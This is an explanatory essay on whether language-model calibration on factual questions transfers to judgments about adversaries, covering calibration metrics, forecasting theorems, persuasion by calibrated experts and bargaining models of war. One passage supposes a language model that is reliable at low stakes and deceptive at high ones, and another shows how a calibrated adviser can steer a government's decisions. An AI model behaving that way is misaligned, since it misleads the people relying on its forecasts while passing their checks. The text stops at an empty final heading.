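# Does calibration on factual questions carry over to AI beliefs about adversaries?

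## What calibration is and why beliefs about an adversary are a harder case

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often those things turn out to be true. If a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. The same test works for a language model, which should be right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Researchers mostly run this test on questions with known answers, such as trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. Decisions in a conflict depend on other judgments, about how strong a rival is, what it wants, how much it will endure and how sensibly it chooses. Whether good calibration on facts is a reason to expect good calibration about rivals depends first on what the tests measure.

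### Measuring calibration

Suppose three models answer the same hundred questions and each gets seventy right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% to sixty answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% to the other forty, of which 16 are right. Model C assigns 60% to each of its right answers and 50% to each of its wrong ones.

| Model | Calibration | Discrimination | ECE | Brier score |
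|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | exact | none | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | exact | some | 0 | 0.15 |
| C | poor | perfect | 0.43 | 0.187 |

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Model A is calibrated but has no discrimination. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a psychology paper on people's confidence in their own performance, describes the same problem in a person who states their average success rate on every trial. That person is well calibrated on average, but their stated confidence doesn't help distinguish successful trials from failures. Model C discriminates but is poorly calibrated.

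To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. For model C, that is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.43. The result depends on the number of bands. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), a uniformly confident system also gets a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high.

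The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 or 0, so lower is better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence each time averages 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses as the baseline for its test of fifteen models.

Squaring the error discourages exaggeration. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), an analyst in 2012 thinks it 60% likely that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will last the year. If her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, saying 60% earns her 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.60, so she does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.24 for saying 60% and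 0.40 for saying 100%, so she does best by reporting what she thinks.

However, a Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration. *How to measure metacognition* gives Murphy's decomposition of the score: the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how far the probabilities spread. For model B, that gives 0.21 + 0 − 0.06 = 0.15. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues call Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated of their models based on its Brier score, they are partly crediting it for discrimination. In their own breakdown, the model is underconfident on all four types of question.

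### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The ConfidenceBench prompt requests a letter for the answer and a number from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence. This method works even on commercial models whose internals are closed. ConfidenceBench acknowledges that the number may partly reflect the wording of the request.

Researchers with more access can read token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats each of the ten digits as a confidence band, so 8 covers 0.8 to 0.9, and averages the bands' midpoints, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit. A probability of 0.6 on the digit 8 and 0.4 on the digit 9 gives 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95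 = 0.89. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes another version, which asks the model whether an answer is true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence.

Repeated sampling does not need such access. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of asking a model the same question ten times and, if six answers agree, taking its confidence to be 0.6. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes a weakness in this method, which is that a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time.

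An internal probe is a small formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025) fits one on 10,000 recorded activations in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. The probe then needs only one pass through the model per question, while sampling typically needs ten to twenty answers.

These methods can give very different results. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models which variables in a network directly cause which others. On one network, Qwen2.5-72B had an ECE below 0.001 when it stated its confidence and about 0.95 when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities. With another model on another network, token probabilities gave the lowest ECE. So a finding of good calibration applies only to the model and method tested, and a comparison between beliefs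 about facts and beliefs about adversaries has to use the same method for both.

### What one can believe about an adversary

A belief about an adversary may concern its capability, intention, resolve or rationality, and different facts would make each kind of belief true.

The CIA paper *Notes in National Intelligence* defines capabilities as courses of action within a foreign power's reach that would affect American security if carried out. A judgment about capabilities concerns a fact that already exists, such as how many missiles or how much enriched uranium a country has, and inspectors, defectors or a war may reveal it. Friedman and Zeckhauser class Iran's nuclear programme as a question that was answerable in principle but not in practice, because analysts could not reach the officials and sites that would settle it. How well an army fights is even harder to judge, since only fighting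 shows it. Analysts have both underestimated and overestimated capabilities. In *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), edited by Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo recounts how British intelligence underrated the German military until the mid-1930s and then exaggerated its strength until early 1939.

Intention is what the rival means to do with its capabilities. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, also from the CIA, calls for a list of what the enemy can do and, where the evidence allows, the relative probability that it will do each. The true answer is the goal or decision that the rival's leaders hold at the time. They may not have one yet, and they may change their minds later, so even what they eventually do is imperfect evidence. Archives sometimes settle the question decades later, but contemporaries often fail to. When Soviet troops left Afghanistan,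 Ronald Reagan changed his view of Soviet aims, while his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, concluded only that the Soviets had realised they could not win. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) found that leaders attended to vivid, personal information, while intelligence agencies attended to military inventories.

Resolve is how much a party will endure rather than give way. Joshua Kertzer of Harvard, in a talk summarised in NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), stressed that nobody can observe it directly and that the other side's breaking point is hard to work out. That breaking point is a threshold, which events reveal only in part. If a state yields under sanctions, its threshold was lower than the harm they imposed. If it holds out, the threshold is higher, but we don't learn by how much, and if nobody presses it we learn almost nothing. A state may also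 defy a threat it believes. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Saddam Hussein as expecting American action and choosing to resist anyway. *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) found in a survey experiment that ordinary Americans judge resolve largely by capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, but this doesn't establish whether those cues are reliable.

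An adversary is rational if it chooses means that serve its ends, given what it knows. Of the four, rationality has the least definite true answer. A strange decision may be a blunder or a sensible step towards a goal the observer has not understood, and the observer cannot tell which without knowing the goal. Margaret Hermann's chapter in the collection by Kuznar and colleagues treats leaders' rationality as bounded by their beliefs, experience and sense of whether they are winning or losing. Leaders who think things are going badly tend to take more risks. That tendency is a pattern over many choices, and a crisis may offer only two or three. In a laboratory game, the experimenter can program the opponent and so know exactly how rational it is, but no archive gives a comparable answer for a real government.

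### Where the comparison with a factual test breaks down

Few judgments about adversaries are ever checked against what happened. The fifteen models in ConfidenceBench answered 200 questions three times each, giving about 9,000 scored replies, while Friedman and Zeckhauser's database of declassified American intelligence estimates contains 379 documents from thirty years. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence analysts' favoured techniques have mostly not been tested systematically. Sample size matters because calibration compares stated confidence with how often judgments prove correct. Estimating the success rate of 80% judgments to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 independent judgments made at 80%. The cases that do get checked are also a skewed sample. An attack leads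 to a commission of inquiry, but when no attack comes, it may remain unclear whether anyone had planned one.

Each crisis is also unique, so it is not obvious which other cases an 80% judgment should be grouped with. Judgments about one rival are also not independent of each other, and fifty that rest on the same premise count for little more than one. In a commentary on the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli think tank JISS describes an assessment environment in which Hamas was assumed to be deterred and concerned with governing, and warning signs were repeatedly interpreted in that light.

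Beliefs about a trivia question don't change its answer, but acting on a belief about an adversary may change what the adversary does. Suppose a model puts the chance of an attack this month at 80%, the government reinforces the border in response, and the neighbour calls off the attack. The forecast counts as a miss, though 80% may have been a sound estimate of what would have happened if the government had not acted.

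An adversary can also shape the evidence about itself, so more evidence may not bring the observer closer to the truth. Benchmark questions can be hard, but they ask about facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, that don't involve an opponent trying to mislead the observer. An adversary may hide weapons, display dummies, bluff or deny. JISS calls denials weak evidence because they are easy to issue and reverse, and are often used to keep the target debating intentions while preparations finish.

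### A pooled score can hide the failure

Suppose a model makes 1,000 judgments, each with 80% confidence. Of these, 950 are factual, and 779 of them (82%) are right. The other 50 concern adversaries, and 21 of them (42%) are right. In total, 800 are right, so the pool is exactly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Yet the adversary judgments are overconfident by 38 points. Their Brier score is 0.388. If the questions were yes-or-no, a model that always said 50% would have scored better, at 0.25.

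A user could not tell from the pooled figure that anything was wrong. Measuring the gap separately in each group and weighting by size gives an error of 0.038, which still looks harmless because adversaries make up a twentieth of the cases. The user has to look at the adversary group alone to see the problem.

Human experts can be much further off on some questions than on others, even when judging their own work. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares scientists' forecasts for trials they were running with what happened. On average, they gave a 59.6% chance of meeting the trial's main aim (43.3% of trials did), a 78.8% chance of recruiting enough patients (42.7% did) and a 72.2% chance of closing on time (13.4% did). These forecasts were too high by 16, 36 and 59 percentage points.

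### What it would mean for calibration to transfer

"Transfer" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one may say little about another.

One possibility is that calibration itself transfers. A model that is right on about 80% of the factual answers it gives with 80% confidence would then also be right on about 80% of the judgments about rivals it makes with 80% confidence, without any adjustment. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) has a suitable design for testing this. It builds a predictor of correctness on one benchmark, freezes it, and scores it on each of the others. However, its four benchmarks contain only factual and exam questions.

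A weaker claim is that the ranking of models transfers. Two models with ECEs of 0.03 and 0.08 on facts might have ECEs of 0.25 and 0.35 on rivals. A buyer would still be right to prefer the first, even though it would be too poorly calibrated to trust. A model can also stay fairly well calibrated but lose its rank. Among six image classifiers in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, the one with the lowest ECE in development, 0.019, had the second highest on outside images, though it was still only 0.040.

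The last claim is that a correction learned on facts transfers. If a model's 90% answers are right 80% of the time, one can relabel 90% as 80%. If its 90% judgments about rivals are right only 45% of the time, the relabelling narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy from 45 points to 35, which is still far too large. If they are right 95% of the time, it widens the gap from 5 points to 15. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) shows both effects within mathematics. Corrections learned on an easier problem set carried over to a harder one, but those learned on the harder set generally did harm on the easier one.

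Calibration might transfer because a model may have a general sense of its own uncertainty. Uncertainty between answers could be represented in much the same way inside the model whether the subject is chemistry or a rival's army, so a system that learned to detect it in one subject could detect it in any other. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) offers some support. A calibrator trained on seven question sets gave the best calibration of the methods compared on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks that it had not seen, and the paper attributes this to a transferable "uncertainty grammar". It also found that transfer worked best between similar kinds of task.

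Calibration may not carry over to beliefs about adversaries, because it may be a skill tied to familiar questions. A model can learn that it gets about 80% of similar-looking questions right and report 80% confidence on the next one. Learning this takes many marked answers, and few exist for questions about adversaries. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for a confidence signal that would hold across factual recall, logic and mathematics, but found improvements too inconsistent to show that one exists.

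Even if the optimists are right that models have a general sense of their own uncertainty, it would cover only part of the problem. It helps when a model's ignorance shows up as uncertainty, as when it has no record of a rival's reserves and its answers change from one sample to the next. Successful deception gives the model plentiful, consistent and false evidence. Its samples would then agree and its token probabilities would be high, much as they are when it has learned the correct answer.

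## What the mathematics of calibration guarantees against an opponent who reacts

An opponent that can predict what a forecaster will say can make the forecasts wrong through its choice of actions, without planting false evidence. Statisticians and game theorists have studied this problem since the 1980s and have proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated even against such an opponent. But the method works for someone who knows nothing about the opponent, so calibration achieved this way is a poor reason to trust a forecaster.

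### A forecaster who expects to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a weather forecaster who states the chance of rain for the next day and then sees whether it rains. Her beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. A tester selects days to check, using only information the forecaster had the day before. The tester might select every Monday, or every day with a forecast near 30%. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain that, if the selection never runs out, the gap between her average forecast for the selected days and the share of them with rain will shrink to zero.

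A coherent forecaster is certain that she will be well calibrated, but that certainty may be misplaced. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Dawid thought the theorem counted against treating coherence as the standard of rational belief, because a coherent forecaster has to dismiss the possibility that she is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence. If she corrects her forecasts because of a poor record, she stops being coherent.

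Dawid also gives a condition under which the forecasts will be calibrated, which is roughly that the forecaster's starting beliefs don't rule out the process that generates the events. A broad model of the weather may meet this condition, but a model of an adversary may not, because the adversary's behaviour can depend on the forecasts. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the outcome after every forecast, but governments rarely find out so soon whether a judgment about a rival was right.

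Dawid thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that some coherent set of beliefs could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). He imagined weather that responds to the forecast so that the chance of rain always differs from the chance forecast. For example, an 80% forecast makes the chance of rain 20%. In *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, Mannor and Stoltz credit Oakes's paper and Dawid's *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference* (1985) with showing that a forecaster must randomise to guarantee calibration.

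### How an opponent defeats a predictable forecaster

Suppose that each day a forecaster estimates the chance of a border raid by a neighbour, using a formula from Dawid's paper: the number of raids so far plus one, divided by the number of days so far plus two. The neighbour knows the formula and the record of raids, so it can compute each forecast before it acts. It raids whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays home otherwise.

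| Day | Forecast | What the neighbour does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 50% | stays at home |
| 2 | 1/3 = 33% | raids |
| 3 | 2/4 = 50% | stays at home |
| 4 | 2/5 = 40% | raids |
| 5 | 3/6 = 50% | stays at home |
| 6 | 3/7 = 43% | raids |

A raid follows every forecast below 50%, and no raid follows a forecast of 50% or more. Changing the forecaster's formula doesn't help, because any forecast below 50% is too low by more than 50 points and any forecast of 50% or more is too high by at least 50 points. The Brier score therefore can't fall below 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every day.

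A tester who used wide bands could miss the problem. From the third day on, every forecast lies between 40% and 50%, and raids come on half the days. If the tester groups all forecasts from 40% to 60% into one band, the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though the neighbour has beaten her every day.

### Escaping by randomising

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against nature. Any forecaster who doesn't randomise will do badly on some sequence of events. The paper proves that randomising lets her bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies.

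To see why randomising helps, suppose the forecaster has settled near 50% and tosses a coin each morning to choose between forecasting 49% and 51%. The neighbour must decide whether to raid without seeing the toss, so it can't save its raids for the 49% days. Over many days, raids follow the two forecasts about equally often. If the neighbour raids on half of all days, both forecasts are about right. If it raids more often, the forecaster raises both forecasts.

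Foster and Vohra (2011), in their later review *Calibration*, prove the result using a game in which the forecaster's loss is her calibration score. The score works like ECE, with a separate group for each probability she uses, but it squares the gaps before averaging them. She chooses her forecasts from a fixed list, such as multiples of 10%. If nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any odds at which it randomises, she could work out the true chance of each event and keep her score low by announcing the nearest number on her list. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, she has a randomised strategy that does equally well without knowing nature's strategy.

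The theorem covers every sequence of events, including one that an opponent chooses round by round. For any margin of error, the probability that the forecaster's calibration score lies within it approaches one as the number of rounds grows. She doesn't need to assume that the opponent is rational or that its behaviour follows any pattern. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, Foster calls it a "curious property" of calibration that one can guarantee it even when forecasting an opponent.

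The guarantee holds only if the opponent can't see the result of the forecaster's randomisation before acting. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except her randomisation. If a government moves troops in response to each morning's forecast and the neighbour watches before deciding, the neighbour learns that result. Gupta and Ramdas also prove that, in general, the calibration error can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many rounds, and few rivalries offer hundreds of comparable rounds.

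The theorem also gives no reason to expect calibration from a language model that states 80% confidence in a judgment about a rival. Foster and Vohra's forecaster keeps a record of her past forecasts and their outcomes, and uses it to choose the next forecast. A model that learned to express confidence on trivia questions doesn't do this. A developer could build such a procedure around the model, but the guarantee would come from the procedure and would hold even if the model knew nothing.

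### Calibrated forecasts can be useless

Suppose raids come on alternate nights. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters on a sequence like this. One says 100% before each event and 0% otherwise, and the other says 50% every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Foster and Vohra add a third forecaster, who says 90% before each event and 10% otherwise. She is miscalibrated by ten points every time, but her Brier score is only 0.01. A commander deciding when to wake the garrison would much prefer her to the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

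A more demanding test may not expose an ignorant forecaster either. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that pass or fail a forecaster after a fixed number of rounds. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, then someone who knows only how the test works can also have at least a 95% chance, by randomising their forecasts in the right way. So a good record can't by itself prove that a forecaster understands the process.

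Some tests avoid Sandroni's result. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task for which nobody knows an efficient method. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart designed another, which checks whether each of several forecasters is calibrated given what the others predicted, and an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass it. Foster and Vohra note that scoring rules are good for ranking two forecasters, though these rules can't establish that one forecaster is right about an unknown process. Someone choosing an AI system to judge rivals would therefore learn more from running two systems on the same rivals than from checking the calibration of one.

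### Whether rational opponents can predict each other

Calibration requires only that forecasts match frequencies over time. A stricter standard would require each player to learn the probabilities of the other's next actions. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, prove that in some games perfectly rational players can't both meet this standard, whatever method they use.

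Foster and Young's example is matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads half the time, and each can correctly predict the other's odds. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the coins show, and each player knows only their own tastes.

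Suppose A looks at the past rounds and predicts that B will probably play tails. A's best choice is then to play tails with certainty. If B predicts well, she foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, but a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If B gives A a 12.7% chance of playing heads, for example, her enjoyment of the four prizes, weighted by 12.7% and 87.3%, must come out exactly equal for her two choices. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, and at any point in the game there are only finitely many predictions she could have reached, so the probability of an exact balance is zero and at least one player predicts badly in every round.

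This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who look ahead, for two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Small random amounts alter the payoffs once, before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational, put less weight on later rounds, and learn only from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other.

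This is consistent with the result on randomised forecasts. If B plays heads on half the days, A can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% every day, even though B had made up her mind each morning.

There are several ways to weaken the conclusion. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players do learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet. If both players in matching pennies believe the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias, each will choose heads or tails without randomizing in nearly every round, which the other had ruled out. Brookings' *The possible and the impossible in multi agent learning* stresses that the conclusion also requires players to be uncertain enough about each other's payoffs. In the dollar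 version of the game they know these payoffs, and the problem disappears.

The assumption of perfect rationality looks more vulnerable to me than the assumption about payoffs.

The proof requires a player to choose one action with certainty whenever it is even slightly better than the other. It doesn't apply to someone who randomises between options of nearly equal value, and real leaders are unlikely to weigh their options so finely.

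The theorem also concerns the players, not observers. Foster and Young point out that average behaviour may look regular to an observer. In games like matching pennies, if each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads as often as before and plays the best response to that, the long-run frequencies of their choices settle at the equilibrium. An AI system that forecasts a conflict between two other states is an observer, while one that advises a government whose moves the rival can see is much closer to a player.

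### What calibrated players achieve in repeated games

In *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, Foster and Vohra (1997) proved that if both players make calibrated forecasts of each other and choose the best action given their forecast in every round, the frequencies with which they play each pair of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if an umpire privately recommended an action to each of them, and neither can gain by disobeying as long as the other obeys. The players in the theorem have no umpire and coordinate through their shared history.

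Calibrated players can do better in a correlated equilibrium than in a Nash equilibrium, where each side randomises independently. In a three-action game by Lloyd Shapley, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player an average payoff of 1/3 per round. A correlated equilibrium of the same game gives each player 1/2, and Foster and Vohra show that players with suitable calibrated forecasts can reach it.

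The result requires a fixed rule for choosing between equally good actions. In the paper's example without such a rule, two players of matching pennies each forecast a 50% chance that the other will play heads in every round, so heads and tails look equally good. Both happen to play heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. Each player's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the coins always match, so the player who wants them to differ loses every round.

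A correlated equilibrium may also be a bad outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect. Both sides can therefore be calibrated and still harm each other, for example by failing to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war.

### How an expert can pass the test and still steer a decision

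So far the forecaster has only wanted to be right. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who also cares what the decision-maker does. She knows the true probabilities, while he knows nothing about the process and can only compare her past forecasts with what happened. As long as she passes this calibration test, he believes her forecast and acts on it. If she fails, she is penalized.

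The forecaster can always pass the calibration test by telling the truth, but she can also pass by grouping days with different risks and announcing the average risk. In Jain and Perchet's rain example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 80%, so the true chance of rain is always 80% or 20%. They show that over ten days, truthful forecasts and vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40% both pass the test, while forecasts of 100% and 0% fail.

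An adviser can use the same construction to steer a government. Suppose the true risk of a raid is 80% on fifty days and 20% on another fifty, and the government mobilises whenever the forecast is at least 60%. An adviser who wants more mobilisation says 60% on all fifty dangerous days and on twenty-five of the safer ones, and 20% on the remaining twenty-five. On average, raids come on 40 + 5 = 45 of the seventy-five days with a 60% forecast, which is 60%, and on five of the other twenty-five, which is 20%. She is perfectly calibrated, and the government mobilises on seventy-five days instead of the fifty it would with truthful forecasts. Her Brier score is 0.22, against 0.16 for truthful forecasts, but the government would notice the difference only if it had a truthful adviser to compare her with.

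Calibration lets her hide differences between days but stops her from exaggerating them for long. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with a financial platform that knows the chance of a good market is always either 5% or 95%. It gains from looking precise, but also from vague forecasts that keep users on the site. For some values of these gains, its best strategy is to announce 15% and 85%. On a 5% day, it says 15% with probability 8/9 and 85% with probability 1/9, and on a 95% day it reverses these odds. It would prefer to announce 0% and 100%, but it would then fail the calibration test.

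Their main theorem assumes that the process keeps the same statistical pattern over time and that the penalty for failing the test is high. Under these assumptions, the expert's best long-run payoff equals what she could get by publicly committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. A rival that reacts to the government's actions would break the first assumption, though an adviser could still merge dangerous days with safe ones. Dropping the test and learning from which actions have worked well does not necessarily protect the decision-maker, because the expert can guarantee herself at least as much, and sometimes more, against a common class of such learning rules.

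### Nine small promises and one large one

Jain and Perchet's expert chooses what to say about events she doesn't control. A rival that makes promises also controls whether it keeps them, so it can decide which of the forecaster's errors will be the harmful one.

Suppose a rival makes ten promises. Nine are worth 1 each to a government that relies on them, and the tenth is worth 100. The government gains a promise's value if the rival keeps it and loses the same amount if the rival breaks it. A forecaster gives each promise a 90% chance of being kept. The rival keeps the nine small promises and breaks the large one. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the promises were kept, and her Brier score is 0.09, which looks excellent.

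At 90%, relying on a promise has an expected value of 0.8 times its worth, so the government relies on all ten and expects to gain 0.8 × 109 = 87.2. Instead it gains 9 and loses 100, for a net loss of 91. If the broken promise had been picked at random, the average result would have been a gain of 87.2. The forecast was right about how many promises the rival would break, but the government lost because the rival chose to break the one worth 100.

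Foster and Vohra's randomised method wouldn't have prevented this, because its calibration score gives every round the same weight. A language model that was reliable at low stakes and deceptive at high ones could exploit a calibrated forecaster in the same way. Foster and Vohra describe a similar problem in finance, where fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while concealing the risk of a rare, large loss.

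### Calibration within subgroups and by stakes

One remedy is to require calibration within groups of cases as well as overall. In the example, the forecaster was ten points too low on small promises, which the rival always kept, and ninety points too high on the large one. Measuring calibration separately for small and large promises would have shown both errors, but only after the loss.

Whether a forecaster appears calibrated depends on how the days are grouped. Foster and Vohra give a sequence in which two quiet days alternate with two days that each have an event. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But an event always follows two quiet days in a row, and only a test that scores the days after such pairs separately will detect this.

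In theory, a forecaster can satisfy many such tests at once. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra about rules that select rounds using earlier outcomes and the current forecast. For any list of such rules, even an infinite one, some randomised method is calibrated on every group of rounds the rules select, whatever happens. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) gives a general procedure for enforcing most popular forms of calibration, though in some cases it takes too much computation to be practical. A procedure by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine comes closer to what a decision-maker needs. As Foster and Vohra describe it, the procedure sorts cases into categories and earns almost as much on average as a player who knew how the opponent behaves in each category. A decision-maker could use levels of stakes as the categories.

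These guarantees hold over the long run, and high-stakes cases are rare. A rival that keeps only 37% of its high-stakes promises would still keep three in a row about one time in twenty. If a rival keeps 90% of them, a forecaster would need to see about 140 independent high-stakes promises to estimate that rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

Dividing the cases more finely makes the shortage worse. Four kinds of belief, three levels of stakes and five rivals make sixty groups. Testing an 80% forecast to the same precision takes 250 judgments per group, so a full test would take 15,000, far more than the 379 documents in Friedman and Zeckhauser's database could supply.

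Weighting each forecast by its stakes avoids the need to divide the cases, but it doesn't add data. In the ten-promises example, the rival kept promises worth 9 out of 109, or about 8% by value, which is far below the 90% forecasts. But the 8% figure depends almost entirely on one promise. By a standard formula (the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights), the ten promises carry about as much information as 1.2 equally weighted ones.

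A government can sometimes reduce the stakes instead of waiting for more data. If it can split the promise worth 100 into a hundred steps worth 1 each, it loses only 1 if the rival breaks its word at the first step, and it can then stop. Two states can dismantle weapons in stages this way, but they can't divide a promise not to launch a surprise attack into small steps.

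## Why two calibrated rivals can still disagree about who would win

A rival that chooses which promise to break can hurt a government whose forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Two rivals can also go to war when both are calibrated and neither has lied, because each knows its own strength but has to guess the other's.

### Fearon's bargaining account of war

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what stops sensible governments from doing so. In his example, two parties must divide $100. Either can instead start a war, which costs each $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the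 bargaining range.

The argument assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling, and that the parties can divide the prize finely. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can usually add money or concessions on other issues. Powell (2006) argues that the real obstacle in such disputes is that the parties can't commit to a deal.

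The bargaining range can disappear if the two sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. If A puts its chance of winning at p, it will accept no less than 100p − 10. If B puts its own chance at r, it will accept no less than 100r − 10. A deal exists only if these two minimums add up to 100 or less:

100p − 10 + 100r − 10 ≤ 100, so p + r ≤ 1.2.

The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can therefore add up to as much as 120% and still allow a deal, because the combined cost of war is 20% of the prize. A lower cost leaves less room for disagreement. If war cost each side only 2% of the prize, the limit would be 104%.

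The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. When the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%, political scientists call it mutual optimism. Blainey attributed it mostly to moods and nationalism, but Fearon asked how rational leaders could disagree. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational people with the same information should reach the same probability. If they disagree, at least one of them must have private information, such as about its own troops or war plans.

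### Two strong sides

Suppose each of two rivals is equally likely to be strong or weak, independently of the other, and knows only its own type. Two rivals of the same type each have a 50% chance of winning, and a strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong side therefore estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and a weak side estimates its chance at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The prize is again worth 100, and war reduces each side's payoff by 10.

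| A | B | A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum | A's true chance | Deal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | 70% | 70% | 1.4 | 50% | no |
| strong | weak | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 90% | yes |
| weak | strong | 30% | 70% | 1.0 | 10% | yes |
| weak | weak | 30% | 30% | 0.6 | 50% | yes |

When both are strong, each insists on at least 60 of the 100, and no division gives both that much. Yet both are calibrated. Suppose there are 400 disputes, 100 for each combination of strong and weak, and all end in war. In the 200 where A is strong, it wins 50 of the 100 wars against strong rivals and 90 of the 100 against weak ones, for a total of 140 out of 200, or exactly 70%. That figure averages a 50% chance and a 90% chance, much as Jain and Perchet's expert blends different risks to pass a calibration test, although here nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

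Now suppose that rivals fight only when no deal exists. All the wars are then between two strong sides, and each side wins half of them. Judged on these wars alone, both sides would look overconfident by 20 points. Their Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%. Over all 400 disputes, their forecasts score 0.21.

So finding that both sides expected to win before a war is weak evidence that leaders are overconfident in general. The same selection could mislead someone who tests a language model on a list of past wars. Lowering a strong side's estimate from 70% to 50% would match the outcomes of the wars, but the new estimate would be 20 points too low across all the disputes.

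### Whether rational rivals would still fight

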